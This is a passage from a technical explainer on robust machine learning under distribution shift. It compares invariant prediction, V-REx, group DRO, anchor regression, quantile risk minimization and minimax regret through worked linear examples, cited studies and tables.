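If $v$ is at most $V$, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is the one that is best at $v=V$, which is $b=2/(2+V)$. Its worst-case risk is $2V/(2+V)$, while the invariant predictor, $b=0$, has a risk of 2. The invariant predictor is therefore too cautious for any finite $V$, but the difference in risk, $4/(2+V)$, shrinks from 0.5 at $V=6$ to about 0.04 at $V=100$. If $v$ has no limit, $b=0$ has the lowest worst-case risk, because the risk of any other predictor grows without bound as $v$ increases.

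Group DRO reaches these solutions if one of the training environments has $v=V$, and group DRO's solution also tends to $b=0$ as $V$ grows without limit. Unlike group DRO, the variance penalty can give the solution for $v=6$ using only data with $v=1$ and $v=2$. But nothing in those data indicates that 6 is the right value, so someone has to choose it.

The choice of $V$ doesn't have to be accurate. A predictor with weight $b$ beats the invariant one as long as $v<4/b-2$. For a predictor prepared for $V$, that means $v<2V+2$, so using $X_2$ is still better than ignoring it when the true shift is twice as large as expected.

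These results assume that new environments change only $v$. If the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ also changes, the invariant predictor's risk is no longer constant, and none of the predictors in the table has a guarantee.

### When the mean shifts instead of the noise

*Anchor Regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method with an explicit setting for the size of the shift. The method uses the average error in each environment as well as the overall squared error. Eastwood and colleagues list it among methods that assume shifts in the mean.

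In the linear model, this can matter when $v=1$ everywhere but $X_2$ is shifted up by 1 in the first training environment and down by 1 in the second. The average error is then $b$ in the first environment and $-b$ in the second. Squaring removes the sign, so the risk is $2(1-b)^2+2b^2$ in both. Because the risks are equal for every $b$, ERM, group DRO and V-REx all select $b=0.5$, whatever the value of $\beta$.

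Anchor regression splits the pooled risk into the part that arises within environments, $2(1-b)^2+b^2$, and the part due to the average errors, $b^2$. It multiplies the second part by a factor $\gamma$:

$$2(1-b)^2+b^2+\gamma b^2.$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is ERM. Larger values give the risk under shifts $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in training, so $\gamma=9$ prepares for shifts of 3 in either direction and selects $b=1/6$. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, $b$ goes to 0. Like the variance penalty, anchor regression moves from ordinary prediction to invariance, but it uses a difference between the environments that the risks alone do not contain. (With a third training environment in which $X_2$ has no shift, the risks would differ, and V-REx would also reduce $b$.)

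### When is an invariant predictor the best possible?

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives a more general condition. It studies predictors that people can respond to, such as an insurer's formula for car premiums. If the formula uses the car's colour, customers can lower their premium by choosing another colour without reducing their risk of a claim, whereas if it uses safety features, installing more of them lowers both.

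Divide the inputs into stable ones, whose relation to $Y$ never changes, and the rest. The invariant predictor is the best prediction from the stable inputs alone. Kühne and colleagues prove that it has the lowest possible worst-case risk if every environment $e$ has a counterpart $e'$ with two properties: the stable inputs have the same distribution as in $e$, and the other inputs add no information about $Y$. The proof is short:

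1. The invariant predictor has the same risk in $e$ and $e'$, since its risk depends only on the stable inputs and their relation to $Y$.
2. In $e'$, no predictor can beat it, because the other inputs are useless there. So any rival has a risk in $e'$ at least as high as the invariant predictor's risk in $e$.
3. This is true for every $e$, so the rival's worst risk is at least as high as the invariant predictor's.

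In Colored MNIST, colour adds no information in an environment where it matches the label half the time. In the linear model, no finite $v$ makes $X_2$ useless. Kühne and colleagues also cover this case, by allowing a sequence of environments in which the advantage of using the other inputs shrinks to zero. In the linear model that advantage is $4/(2+v)$, which shrinks to zero if $v$ can grow without limit.

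Even when shifts are unlimited, the invariant predictor may not have the lowest worst-case error. In one of their examples, $Y$ is the result of a fair coin flip, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ that can change in any way between environments. $X_1$ is an exact copy of $Y$ when $X_2=0$, and a copy with errors in, say, 10% of cases when $X_2=1$. How well $X_1$ predicts $Y$ depends on how often $X_2$ is 1, so $X_1$ is not a stable input. The invariant predictor ignores both inputs and gives each result a probability of one half, for an expected squared error of 0.25. But $X_1$ remains informative however $X_2$ changes, and a predictor that gives 90% probability to the result $X_1$ indicates has an expected squared error of at most 0.09 in every environment.

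An input can also be stable without being a cause of $Y$. Kühne and colleagues use a set called the stable blanket, which contains the causes of $Y$, the effects of $Y$ that no intervention alters directly or through another effect, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that predicting from this set is at least as good in every environment as predicting from the causes alone. Suppose the linear model has a third input, $X_3$, equal to $Y$ plus noise whose variance is always 1. The best combination of $X_1$ and $X_3$ has a risk of 2/3 in every environment, compared with 2 for $X_1$ alone. Because its risk is lower and does not vary, a strong variance penalty would select it over the purely causal predictor.

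One test of these ideas used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several light sensors. The task was to predict a binary label computed from one infrared sensor. An opponent then chose among up to 49 settings that altered two other sensors, to make the average prediction as low as possible. This worked well only against the classifier that used all inputs, which had the highest error when many settings were available. Once the opponent could choose from at least a tenth of the settings, a method that averages classifiers over sets of inputs that pass an invariance test tied with one other classifier for the lowest error. In the same study's simulations, the predictor that used all inputs did well when interventions were weak and much worse when they were strong, as in the linear model.

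### Can equal risks reveal the causes?

With only $X_1$ and $X_2$ as inputs, the equal-risk predictor in the linear model is also the causal one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, by Krueger and colleagues, proves two theorems about when the two predictors coincide. Both theorems concern the lowest-risk predictor among those with exactly equal risk across environments, which V-REx approaches as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

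The theorems share three assumptions. All causes of $Y$ must be among the inputs. Interventions may change the inputs from one environment to another, but not how $Y$ depends on its causes. And $Y$ must be equally predictable from its causes for all values of the inputs.

The first theorem also assumes linear relations, normally distributed noise and squared error. For every input, there must be three environments in which an intervention fixes that input at three different values, so ten inputs require 30 environments. A predictor with equal risks across these environments must then have the correct causal coefficients. To see why, suppose its coefficient on some input is wrong by an amount $a$. (If several are wrong, take the input furthest downstream, so that fixing it leaves the others unchanged.) Fixing the input at $x$ contributes $ax$ to the error, which makes the risk a quadratic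 function of $x$. A quadratic takes the same value at two points at most, so three different values of $x$ can all give the same risk only if $a=0$.

The second theorem allows any model, but it requires a loss that only the true probabilities minimize and equal risks under every intervention on the inputs. A predictor that differs from the true mechanism at some input value does worse than the true mechanism in the environment that fixes the inputs at that value. Because the theorem requires infinitely many environments, Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into why the method works.

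Eastwood and colleagues need fewer interventions. They assume that $Y=\beta^\top X+N$, where here $\beta$ stands for the causal coefficients, that predictors are linear and the loss is squared error, and that the causal predictor has the same risk everywhere. The relations among the inputs don't have to be linear. If a predictor's coefficients differ from the causal ones by $d$, its risk in environment $e$ differs from the causal predictor's by

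$$d^\top\,\mathbb E_e[XX^\top]\,d+2\,d^\top\,\mathbb E_e[NX].$$

Their last assumption is that only $d=0$ makes this quantity equal in all environments and no greater than zero, meaning that no other linear predictor has risks that are equal in all environments and as low as the causal predictor's. One intervention on each effect of $Y$, compared with a baseline environment, can be enough to guarantee this. The other inputs need no interventions, as long as they aren't so strongly correlated that their influences can't be separated. In the linear model, two different values of $v$ are enough.

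Without these assumptions, the method can fail in the linear model. Suppose the environments differ only in the variance of $X_1$, and $v$ is always 1. Any predictor of the form $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$ then has the same risk in every environment, and that risk is lowest at $b=2/3$, so the method keeps the spurious feature. (Eastwood and colleagues conclude that the solution uses only one of the two inputs, depending on which noise is larger, but minimizing the risk directly gives a mixture of both.) The predictor with $b=2/3$ is the best choice if $v$ stays at 1, but it does worse than the causal predictor if $v$ later rises above 4.

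The causal predictor is unavailable when a cause is missing from the inputs. Without $X_1$, the only predictor whose risk stays the same as $v$ changes is the one that always predicts the mean of $Y$. That predictor's risk is 3 if the variance of $X_1$ is 1.

If the environments change how $Y$ depends on $X_1$, no common relation exists. Suppose $X_1$ is the only input and has the same variance in two environments, but its coefficient is 1 in one and 2 in the other. The equal-risk predictor then has a coefficient of 1.5, which is wrong in both. Noise in $Y$ that differs between environments is also a problem, because even the correct causal predictor then has unequal risks.

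### Environments that are too similar

The theorems also assume exactly equal risks and unlimited data. If the training environments are nearly the same, almost any predictor has nearly equal risks across them. With $v=1$ and $v=1.01$, the two risks differ by only $0.01b^2$, which sampling noise can easily hide.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, study the same difficulty in IRMv1, the practical version of Invariant Risk Minimization. IRMv1 does not compare risks. It multiplies the predictions by a number $w$ and penalizes the squared slope of each environment's risk at $w=1$. If the slope is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk. In the linear model the slope is

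$$2b\big(b(2+v)-2\big),$$

which is zero if $b=0$ or if $b$ is the best weight for that environment. With $v=1$ and $v=2$, only $b=0$ makes both slopes zero. But with $v=1$ and $v=1.01$, a weight of $b=0.665$ makes both penalties smaller than 0.0001, although the predictor depends heavily on $X_2$.

Yoshida and Slavakis prove that, under a smoothness condition, a model with a low enough total training risk always has a small IRMv1 penalty, even if it achieves that risk by using spurious features. To fix this, they adapt the extrapolation method of Krueger and colleagues, applying it to the penalties instead of the risks. They square the slope for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty for a mixture of environments equal to the mixture of their penalties. They can then give some environments negative weights, as in MM-REx, or penalize the variance of the penalties, as in V-REx.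 They report better accuracy and calibration than earlier variants of IRM on synthetic data and four image datasets.

One drawback of this change is that the penalty is no longer zero for the causal predictor, because individual examples have nonzero slopes even when the average slope is zero. In the linear model with a variance of 1 for $X_1$, the new penalty at $b=0$ is 8 in every environment. Part of it comes from noise in $Y$ that no predictor can remove.

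### Minimizing a quantile of the risks

Instead of choosing the largest shift to prepare for, one can choose how often the predictor is allowed to do badly. Eastwood and colleagues treat environments as random draws from a larger population, such as all the hospitals in a country. *Quantile risk minimization* (QRM) looks for the predictor with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile of risk, which is the level $t$ that its risk stays at or below with probability $\alpha$:

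$$\min_f\ \min\big\{t:\ \Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ this is the median risk, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case, apart from environments with probability zero. (In QRM a larger $\alpha$ is more cautious, while in CVaR a smaller one is. CVaR also averages the risks in the tail, whereas QRM ignores how bad they are beyond the quantile.)

In the linear model, the risk rises with $v$, so the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk is the risk at the $\alpha$-quantile of $v$. Suppose the logarithm of the standard deviation of $N_2$ is normally distributed across environments, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then $v$ exceeds 3.6 in 10% of environments and 10.2 in 1%. QRM therefore selects $b=0.36$ at $\alpha=0.9$ and $b=0.16$ at $\alpha=0.99$.

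In practice the distribution is unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues' algorithm, EQRM, estimates the distribution of risks from the training environments at each step:

1. Calculate the model's risk in every training environment.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these risks, usually by placing a bell curve on each one and averaging the curves.
3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile of this distribution.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the quantile.

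The smoothing matters because it gives some probability to risks higher than any in training. A simpler version fits a single normal distribution, which gives the objective

$$\bar R+z_\alpha\hat s,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution and $\hat s$ is the standard deviation calculated with $m-1$ in place of $m$. For the four risks 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, this is 0.338 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 0.451 at $\alpha=0.99$. The objective is the same as RVP's, with $\lambda=z_\alpha\sqrt{m/(m-1)}$.

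As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM converges to the lowest-risk equal-risk predictor, if one exists. In the normal version, the objective of any equal-risk predictor is its risk $R_0$. The EQRM solution's objective can't be higher, so $\bar R+z_\alpha\hat s\le R_0$. This means $\bar R$ is at most $R_0$ and, if losses are never negative, $\hat s$ is at most $R_0/z_\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $z_\alpha$ grows without limit, so $\hat s$ goes to zero. The version with several bell curves behaves the same way if their width is proportional to $\hat s$. Under the assumptions of the causal recovery theorem, the limit is the causal predictor.

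This limit comes from the smoothing and may not reflect the population of environments. If $v$ never exceeds 6 in the population, the true worst-case solution at $\alpha=1$ is $b=0.25$. EQRM with a fixed number of environments still goes to $b=0$, because its fitted distribution includes risks that never occur. So QRM and EQRM can disagree at $\alpha=1$, and the causal predictor is the right choice for the worst case only if the population contains extreme shifts.

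With few environments, $\alpha$ also stops being a realistic probability. In the linear model with two training environments, the normal version selects group DRO's predictor at $\alpha=0.76$, but preparing for $v=6$ requires an $\alpha$ of about $1-10^{-10}$. For Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues tried values from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$, and the best of them matched V-REx's accuracy (71.4% vs. 71.6%). These values work as penalty strengths, but the failure rates they imply are too small to check with data.

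The probability is meaningful if the training environments are numerous and drawn from the same population as the later ones. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. They suggest, for example, choosing 100 US hospitals at random for training and then deploying the model in all US hospitals. Their simulation of the linear model used 1,000 environments, and the estimates became less accurate with fewer environments.

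They also trained EQRM on animal photographs from 243 wildlife cameras and tested it on photographs from 48 others. Each entry below is either the cross-entropy that a model stays below on the stated share of test cameras or its highest cross-entropy on any test camera.

| Method | Half of cameras | 90% of cameras | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
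| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst new camera, so a low maximum risk over the training cameras did not lead to a low maximum over the new ones. The comparison doesn't include V-REx. EQRM also had a lower average risk than ERM, which its objective doesn't explain. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample or harder than the training ones.

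### Constructing the missing environments

If someone knows which mechanisms may change, a computer can search directly for the worst new environment. Jalaldoust and colleagues start from a causal diagram that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between training and deployment. Among all causal models that agree with both the diagram and the training data, they find the one that gives a classifier the highest risk. The data may not determine the classifier's risk exactly, but they can still bound it, which is called *partial transportability*.

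In one example, a binary input and a binary label share a hidden cause. The new environment combines the label mechanism from the first training environment with the input mechanism from the second. If a classifier errs on about 10% of examples in one training environment and about 5% in the other, its worst-case error in the new environment is about 18%. This is higher than either training error, but not arbitrarily high.

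Causal robust optimization (CRO) turns this search into a training loop. In each round, it finds the worst environment for the current classifier, adds data generated from that environment to a collection, and retrains the classifier to minimize the highest risk over the collection. The retraining step is group DRO, applied to constructed environments instead of the original ones. With enough data, the final classifier has the lowest worst-case risk that the diagram and the training data allow.

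On Colored MNIST, Jalaldoust and colleagues estimated worst-case errors of about 95% for ERM and 90% for group DRO on the original environments. CRO reached about 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey pictures. It first constructed an environment where colour matched the label almost perfectly, then one where the link was reversed, so only shape predicted the label reliably in both. In their example with ten causes, an unstable variable and a stable consequence, CRO selected the stable consequence. Its worst-case error was 5%, compared with 20% for the classifier that uses the causes and about 90% for the one that also uses the unstable variable.

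CRO has an advantage over group DRO and V-REx because the diagram already identifies colour as something that may change. If the diagram is wrong, CRO's guarantee no longer holds. Kühne and colleagues met this problem with their light tunnel, for which they had a partial diagram. Treating that diagram as complete gave a classifier with higher error, probably because a hidden factor such as background light affected several sensors at once.

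## What happens when some environments are harder than others?

Some environments are hard for reasons that no model can fix. One hospital may have an old scanner, or its labels may come from a single hurried reader, so even the best predictor makes more mistakes there. Call the lowest achievable risk in an environment its *noise floor*, $R_e^*$. The rest of a predictor's risk is its excess risk, or regret:

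$$R_e(f)=R_e^*+\text{excess}_e(f).$$

Group DRO and V-REx both use each environment's total risk, although training can reduce only the part above the environment's noise level. A high risk may mean that the model fits an environment poorly or that the environment is noisy, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx treats the two cases alike.

Groups drawn from the same population can have different floors. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* considers two such groups of patients, one of which has had all the other's medical tests and some extra ones. If the model can ignore the extra tests, the group with more tests has a floor no higher than the other's, and usually lower. So the floor depends on the inputs and the type of model as well as on chance.

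### Equal risks through needless errors

Suppose two hospitals have noise floors of 0.05 and 0.30, measured as error rates, and the best predictor reaches both. A second predictor recognizes the easier hospital's images, perhaps from a mark left by the scanner, and reverses the best predictor's answer on about 28% of them, which raises the error rate there from 0.05 to 0.30.

| Predictor | Risks | Mean | V-REx objective | Largest risk | Largest excess risk |
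|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.175 + 0.015625β | 0.30 | 0 |
| With added errors | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

V-REx prefers the predictor with added errors once $\beta$ exceeds $0.125/0.015625=8$. Group DRO ties them, and excess risk favours the best predictor.

If the model can add errors gradually, the damage starts earlier. With a risk of $r$ at the easier hospital, the V-REx objective is

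$$\frac{r+0.30}{2}+\beta\,\frac{(0.30-r)^2}{4},$$

which is lowest at $r=0.30-1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is above 4. The easier hospital's error rate is then 0.175 at $\beta=8$ and 0.275 at $\beta=40$. Penalizing the standard deviation (RVP) has a more abrupt effect, since the error rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.30 as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

A predictor $f$ *Pareto dominates* another predictor $g$ if its risk is no higher in any environment and lower in at least one. Since lowering a risk can't make the group DRO or CVaR objective worse, neither ever prefers $g$, though group DRO may be indifferent, as it is here. The largest excess risk never favours $g$ either. But if $g$ has the smaller variance, V-REx prefers it whenever

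$$\beta>\frac{\bar R(g)-\bar R(f)}{s^2(f)-s^2(g)}.$$

### The levelling-down objection

Political philosophers have long debated the same problem. If equality is good in itself, then making the easier hospital worse improves things in at least one respect, even though it helps nobody. Critics of egalitarianism consider this absurd. Mittelstadt and colleagues bring the objection to machine learning, where most definitions of fairness require smaller gaps between groups. They propose *minimum rate constraints* instead, which require an acceptable level of performance for every group. If the limits on the error rates were 0.10 and 0.35, the best predictor in the example would satisfy both, and the one with added errors would not.

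Some egalitarians reply that inequality is wrong because of the unjust treatment behind it, which doesn't commit them to the view that equal outcomes are always better in some respect. Others define the principle of equality so that it favours outcomes in which everyone is better off over outcomes in which everyone is worse off.

The most common reply is pluralism, the view that equality and people's welfare both matter, so a loss of welfare can outweigh a gain in equality. V-REx is pluralist in this sense because its objective includes the mean risk. But Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that the objection still limits how much weight a pluralist can give to inequality, at least for one way of measuring it.

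We can calculate a similar limit for V-REx. If risks lie between 0 and 1, no environment ever gets a negative gradient weight as long as

$$\beta\le\frac{m}{2(m-1)}.$$

The limit is 1 for two environments and 0.67 for four. Both are far below the 40 that V-REx needs to select shape over grass in the cow example. No method that avoids levelling down can select shape in that example, because the grass classifier dominates it in the training countries. Levelling down may therefore be worthwhile if a shortcut causes the difference in risks, but not if noise does. We can't tell which is the cause from risks of 0.05 and 0.30 alone.

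Fairness penalties can also do worse than level down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained classifiers on the CelebA photographs with a penalty on the difference in true positive rates between men and women. Stronger penalties reduced the difference, but accuracy fell in every group, including the worst one. (Much of their explanation concerns models that fit the training data perfectly.)

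They divide each group's error into noise $N$, bias $B$ (systematic error) and variance $V$, which here means error that depends on the particular training sample. The gap between groups 1 and 2 is

$$\big|(N_1+B_1+V_1)-(N_2+B_2+V_2)\big|.$$

No model can change the noise terms, so if they differ between groups, closing the gap requires more bias or variance in the less noisy group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend evaluating models by worst-group accuracy, because a classifier that answers at random or always gives the same answer also has equal true positive rates across groups.

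### Group DRO and the noisiest group

Needless errors never improve the group DRO objective, but group DRO can accept a much higher risk in an easy environment for a tiny reduction in a noisy one. Słowik and Bottou describe a group whose data come from bad cameras. Its risk is always the highest, so group DRO in effect optimizes for that group alone, and performance on the other groups may deteriorate until it is nearly as bad.

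Suppose the two hospitals' risks are already at their floors of 0.05 and 0.30. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm still keeps increasing the noisy hospital's weight, because its risk is 0.25 higher. With a step size of $\eta_q=0.01$, that hospital has 99.3% of the weight after 2,000 draws from each hospital. If the model then has to trade accuracy in one hospital against accuracy in the other, the easier one has almost no influence.

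A regression example shows the cost. In the noisy environment $Y=2X$ plus noise of variance 3, and in the clean one $Y=X$ plus noise of variance 1. The input $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both, and the model predicts $cX$. Its risks under squared error are

$$R_1(c)=3+(c-2)^2,\qquad R_2(c)=1+(c-1)^2.$$

| Objective | c | Risk, noisy | Risk, clean | Excess, noisy | Excess, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
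| ERM | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| V-REx, β → ∞ | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Smallest maximum excess risk | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Group DRO selects the predictor that is best for the noisy environment alone. Compared with ERM, this lowers the risk by 0.25 in the noisy environment and raises it by 0.75 in the clean one. V-REx selects the same predictor at $\beta=1$, and any stronger penalty raises the risk in both environments. As $\beta \to \infty$, its predictor ends up no better than ERM's in the noisy environment and much worse in the clean one.

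Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derive a general formula for two environments. If the inputs have the same distribution in both, the solution is a weighted average $qf_1+(1-q)f_2$ of the two environments' best predictors, with

$$q=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2D},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the noise variances and $D$ is the mean squared difference between $f_1$ and $f_2$. (The printed formula lacks the 2 in front of $D$, but their result for any number of environments implies it.) With equal noise, each predictor gets half the weight. Once the noise variances differ by at least $D$, the noisier environment's predictor gets all of it. In the regression example they differ by 2 and $D$ is 1.

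### Minimizing the largest excess risk

The natural remedy is to subtract each environment's floor before taking the maximum:

$$\min_f\max_e\big\{R_e(f)-R_e^*\big\}.$$

This is called *minimax regret*. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how it differs from DRO with a small example. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must use the same prediction for both distributions, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

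| Prediction | Risk, constant | Risk, coin flip | Regret, constant | Regret, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6 over 0.3 because the largest risk at 0.6 is 0.26, compared with 0.29 at 0.3. But 0.25 of the risk on the coin flip is noise that no prediction can avoid. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which has a worst-case regret of 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. The prediction 0.3 is also the better compromise because it is midway between the distributions' means, 0.1 and 0.5. V-REx selects 0.6, as DRO does, when $\beta$ is above about 5.8.

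Regret is not always the better criterion, as Agarwal and Zhang show with another example. Suppose the best achievable risks are 0 in one environment and 0.40 in another. Predictor A has risks of 0.50 and 0.90, and predictor B has risks of 0.51 and 0.40. Their largest regrets are 0.50 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects A, even though A's risk is only 0.01 lower in the first environment and 0.50 higher in the second. Group DRO selects B, which they consider arguably the right choice. A low best achievable risk may also reflect overfitting in one environment, in which case regret compares every predictor with an unrealistic standard.

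Subtracting the floors also changes the guarantee for new environments. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* considers environments whose regression function, the average of $Y$ for each input, is a mixture of those seen in training. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the largest squared-error risk over all these environments equals the largest training risk. With unequal noise, it can exceed the largest training risk, but the largest regret still equals the largest training regret. In the regression example, a new environment could combine the slope of 1 with a noise variance of 3. Group DRO's predictor would have a risk of 4 there, compared with a largest training risk of 3. The minimax-regret predictor's excess risk is at most 0.25 for any slope between 1 and 2, however noisy the new environment is.

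### Estimating what each group could achieve

Each group's floor, the lowest risk a model can reach on it, is usually unknown. In *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) first estimate the floors by training on each group alone and recording the lowest risk reached. Their method then minimizes the largest difference between a group's risk and its estimated floor. For convex losses, this takes nearly the same order of computation as group DRO.

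Approximate estimates are enough. If each one is within $\delta$ of the true floor, the selected predictor's largest excess risk is at most $2\delta$ above the minimum. An error that is the same for every group doesn't change which predictor is selected. Small groups are the main difficulty, because a flexible model can fit their few examples perfectly. The floor estimated from training loss is then near zero, and all the group's noise counts as excess risk. Held-out data give a more realistic estimate, but an imprecise one when there are few examples.

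Even with an accurate floor, a group's excess risk can be zero while its best achievable risk is high, because the model is poorly suited to the group or doctors have recorded too few tests for it. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend finding out how well the model can do on each group alone, and then deciding whether those results are acceptable. If they are, they can serve as group DRO's baselines. Otherwise the data or the model needs work, and DRO won't help. Choosing the baselines means deciding how much worse one group's results may be than another's, which can be controversial.

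Wang and colleagues avoid estimating floors by maximizing the smallest *reward*, which measures the improvement over always predicting zero:

$$\mathbb E_e\big[Y^2-(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

If $Y$ has mean zero, this is the part of its variance that the predictor explains. The noise contributes equally to both terms and cancels. In the regression example, the rewards are $4c-c^2$ and $2c-c^2$. The second is smaller for any positive $c$ and is highest at $c=1$, where the risks are 4 and 1.

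This solution is the mixture of the environments' best predictors that is closest to zero, so it keeps effects that the environments share and reduces those that conflict. With slopes of 1 and −1, it would ignore $X$. If the plausible mixtures of environments are restricted to a general convex set, the reward version remains easy to solve, but minimax regret is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact algorithm is known. If every mixture is allowed, both are manageable.

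### How unequal noise leads V-REx to the wrong feature

When the noise in the target differs between environments, a variance penalty can increase a model's dependence on a spurious feature. Take the linear model from before, with $Y=X_1+N_Y$ and $X_2=Y+N_2$. This time the variance of $N_2$ is 1 in both training environments, while the variance of $N_Y$ is 1 in one and 3 in the other. For the predictor $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$, the risk is

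$$(1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_2).$$

The risks are equal only if $b=1$, which means predicting from the effect $X_2$ and ignoring the cause $X_1$. The last column below gives the risks in a new environment where $N_Y$ has variance 3 and $N_2$ has variance 20.

| Predictor | b | Risk, training 1 | Risk, training 2 | Risk, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
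| ERM | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 9.2 |
| Group DRO | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 11.4 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 14.8 |
| V-REx, β → ∞ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

ERM and group DRO also use $X_2$, but V-REx uses it more. In the limit, its training risks are also higher than theirs, so its failure in the new environment isn't offset by better performance in the old ones.

Krueger and colleagues found the same problem on linear tasks from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which some inputs cause the target and others are effects of it. They measured the squared error in the estimated coefficients. When the noise in the effects varied between environments, V-REx's error was at most 0.008, about as low as that of Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM). When the noise in the target varied instead, V-REx's error for the effects' coefficients was 19.2 in one task, compared with 0.10 for IRM. In another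 task, its error for the causes' coefficients was 7.8, compared with 0.04 for IRM.

IRM does better because it requires only that the average of $Y$ given the chosen features be the same in every environment, while V-REx also requires the same spread around that average. In the linear model, the slope that IRMv1 penalizes is zero for the causal predictor at any noise level. For the predictor that uses only $X_2$, the slope is 2 in both environments, so IRMv1 penalizes that predictor even though its risks are equal.

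Krueger and colleagues tried to repair V-REx by subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each risk, as the reward does. In the task where V-REx's error had been 19.2, the correction reduced it to 1.0, which was still ten times IRM's error. In the matching task with constant target noise, the correction raised V-REx's error from 0.008 to 1.4. The linear model may explain both results. In that model, the causal predictor's risk is $\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)$ and the variance of $Y$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X_1)+\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $-\mathrm{Var}(X_1)$, so the correction removes the noise but makes the corrected risks unequal if the variance of $X_1$ differs between environments.

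V-REx can still perform well when some environments are noisier than others. Krueger and colleagues also tested it on simulated control tasks, where noise levels and the distribution of inputs both vary naturally, and it outperformed IRM and ERM. They suggest that its robustness to changes in the inputs outweighed the problem with noise.

Subtracting the best achievable risks doesn't solve the problem either. In the cow example, suppose no classifier can beat the grass classifier in either training country. Its excess risks are then 0 in both, while those of the shape classifier are 0.05 and 0.15. Minimax regret therefore selects grass, as does a penalty of any strength on the variance of the excess risks. The subtraction removes the difference between the grass classifier's risks in the two countries, which had revealed that grass was a shortcut. A suitable baseline would contain only the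 noise that remains after using the stable relation, which is 25% in both countries, but calculating it requires the invariant predictor the method is supposed to find.

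## Why do both objectives fail when a model fits its training data perfectly?

The calculations so far used true risks, which include noise that no model can remove. Training uses the average loss on a finite set of examples, and a large network can bring that loss close to zero in every environment. It can fit a careless reader's wrong labels along with the right ones. Researchers call this *interpolation*, and call a model *overparameterized* if it has more than enough parameters to do it.

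Suppose training has reduced the four risks used earlier by a factor of 100, to 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0035. At $\beta=10$, V-REx's weights relative to ERM's are 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.03, so it takes almost the same steps as ERM. Group DRO still raises the weight of the worst group, D, but very slowly. With a step size of $\eta_q=0.01$, doubling D's weight relative to A's takes about 28,000 draws from each group.

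If every training loss is exactly zero, then so are the mean, the maximum, the CVaR and the variance, so all models that fit the training data perfectly score the same on each of these objectives. One such model may have learned to recognize birds, while another relies on the background and has memorized the few training pictures where the bird doesn't match it, but this difference shows up only on new pictures.

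### Three datasets, with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters on three datasets, in which each group is a combination of a label and a suspected shortcut:

- **Waterbirds.** The backgrounds are oceans, lakes or forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind have the matching background.
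- **CelebA.** The shortcut for hair colour is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.
- **MultiNLI.** The smallest of the six groups contains pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first despite having a negation word, the shortcut for contradiction.

The experiments used a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, for MultiNLI. With standard settings and long training (300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI), both ERM and group DRO fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group.

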